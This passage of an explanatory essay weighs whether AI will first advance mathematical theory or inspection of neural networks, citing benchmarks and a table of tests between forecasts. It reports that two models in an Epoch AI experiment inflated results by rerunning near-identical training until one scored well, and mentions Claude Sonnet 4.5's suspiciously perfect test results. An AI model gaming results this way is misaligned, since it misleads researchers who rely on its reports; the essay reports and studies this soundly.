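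The point about oversight is the strongest of these, because it holds no matter how capable AI becomes. The prediction that experts will stay closely involved is less certain, because AI has become very good at mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had not been able to solve.

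AI has been much worse at inventing ways to train AI. Owen and Bye report that Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique, giving each 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen. Adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the human paper still failed to match it.

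Both of the original models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score well, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method has a 5 per cent chance of looking good in one run, it has a 64 per cent chance of looking good at least once in 20 runs.

Similarly, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that success in much AI research is not. In its two case studies, agents took on the main questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

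The contrast probably exists because mathematicians can check a proof, by computer if necessary, while nobody has an equally strict test of whether a training method is original or an explanation is right. AI should therefore speed up the mathematical part of learning theory first. It can prove what follows from assumptions, but researchers still have to find out whether real networks satisfy those assumptions, as the dispute over µP shows.

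AI can also take over much of the tedious work of inspection, such as labelling features and switching off parts one by one. But it could produce thousands of circuit diagrams that are convincing and wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an AI inspector on networks whose workings they already know, and by making it predict the results of new experiments. For now, AI probably helps theory mostly by working on proofs, and inspection mostly by doing routine work.

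That could change soon. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites METR's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The figure was 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by early 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

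### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Supporters of inspection, theory and exchange can all find encouraging results, so it helps to say in advance what we should expect to see if each forecast is right.

| Observation | What it would favour | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A theory predicts a circuit before anyone has found it | A theory of the class | Not clearly. Theorists derived the waves in addition networks after others had found them. |
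| A theory predicts a scaling law's exponents before training | A theory of the class | No, not reliably in realistic settings. |
| Inspection yields a numerical law that holds across model families | Inspection | No. There are trends, but no established law. |
| Inspectors find a dangerous fault that nobody planted and that behavioural tests missed | Inspection | Partly, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. |
| An idea from another field makes sense of what looked like noise | Outside theory | Yes, in small networks that multiply. |
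| A theory defines a feature, and tools based on it work better than existing ones | An exchange | No. |
| An AI produces a successful theory of deep learning by itself | The view that AI will understand itself first | No. |

The entry for Sonnet 4.5 is only partial because its perfect test results had already made its developers suspicious. They looked inside the model and confirmed that the test was unreliable, but did not discover an unsuspected danger.

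The closest thing to a law that has come from inspecting models is the finding that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word. But there is no formula for how much the share falls, and a law would let someone calculate the share for a new family of models before measuring it.

Predicting scaling exponents would be an especially good test, because it is hard to dispute whether a number is right. Simon and colleagues call it a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. Predicting a circuit leaves more room for generous interpretation, so theorists would need to publish a precise description before anyone looked inside the network. They would also have to report the predictions that failed.
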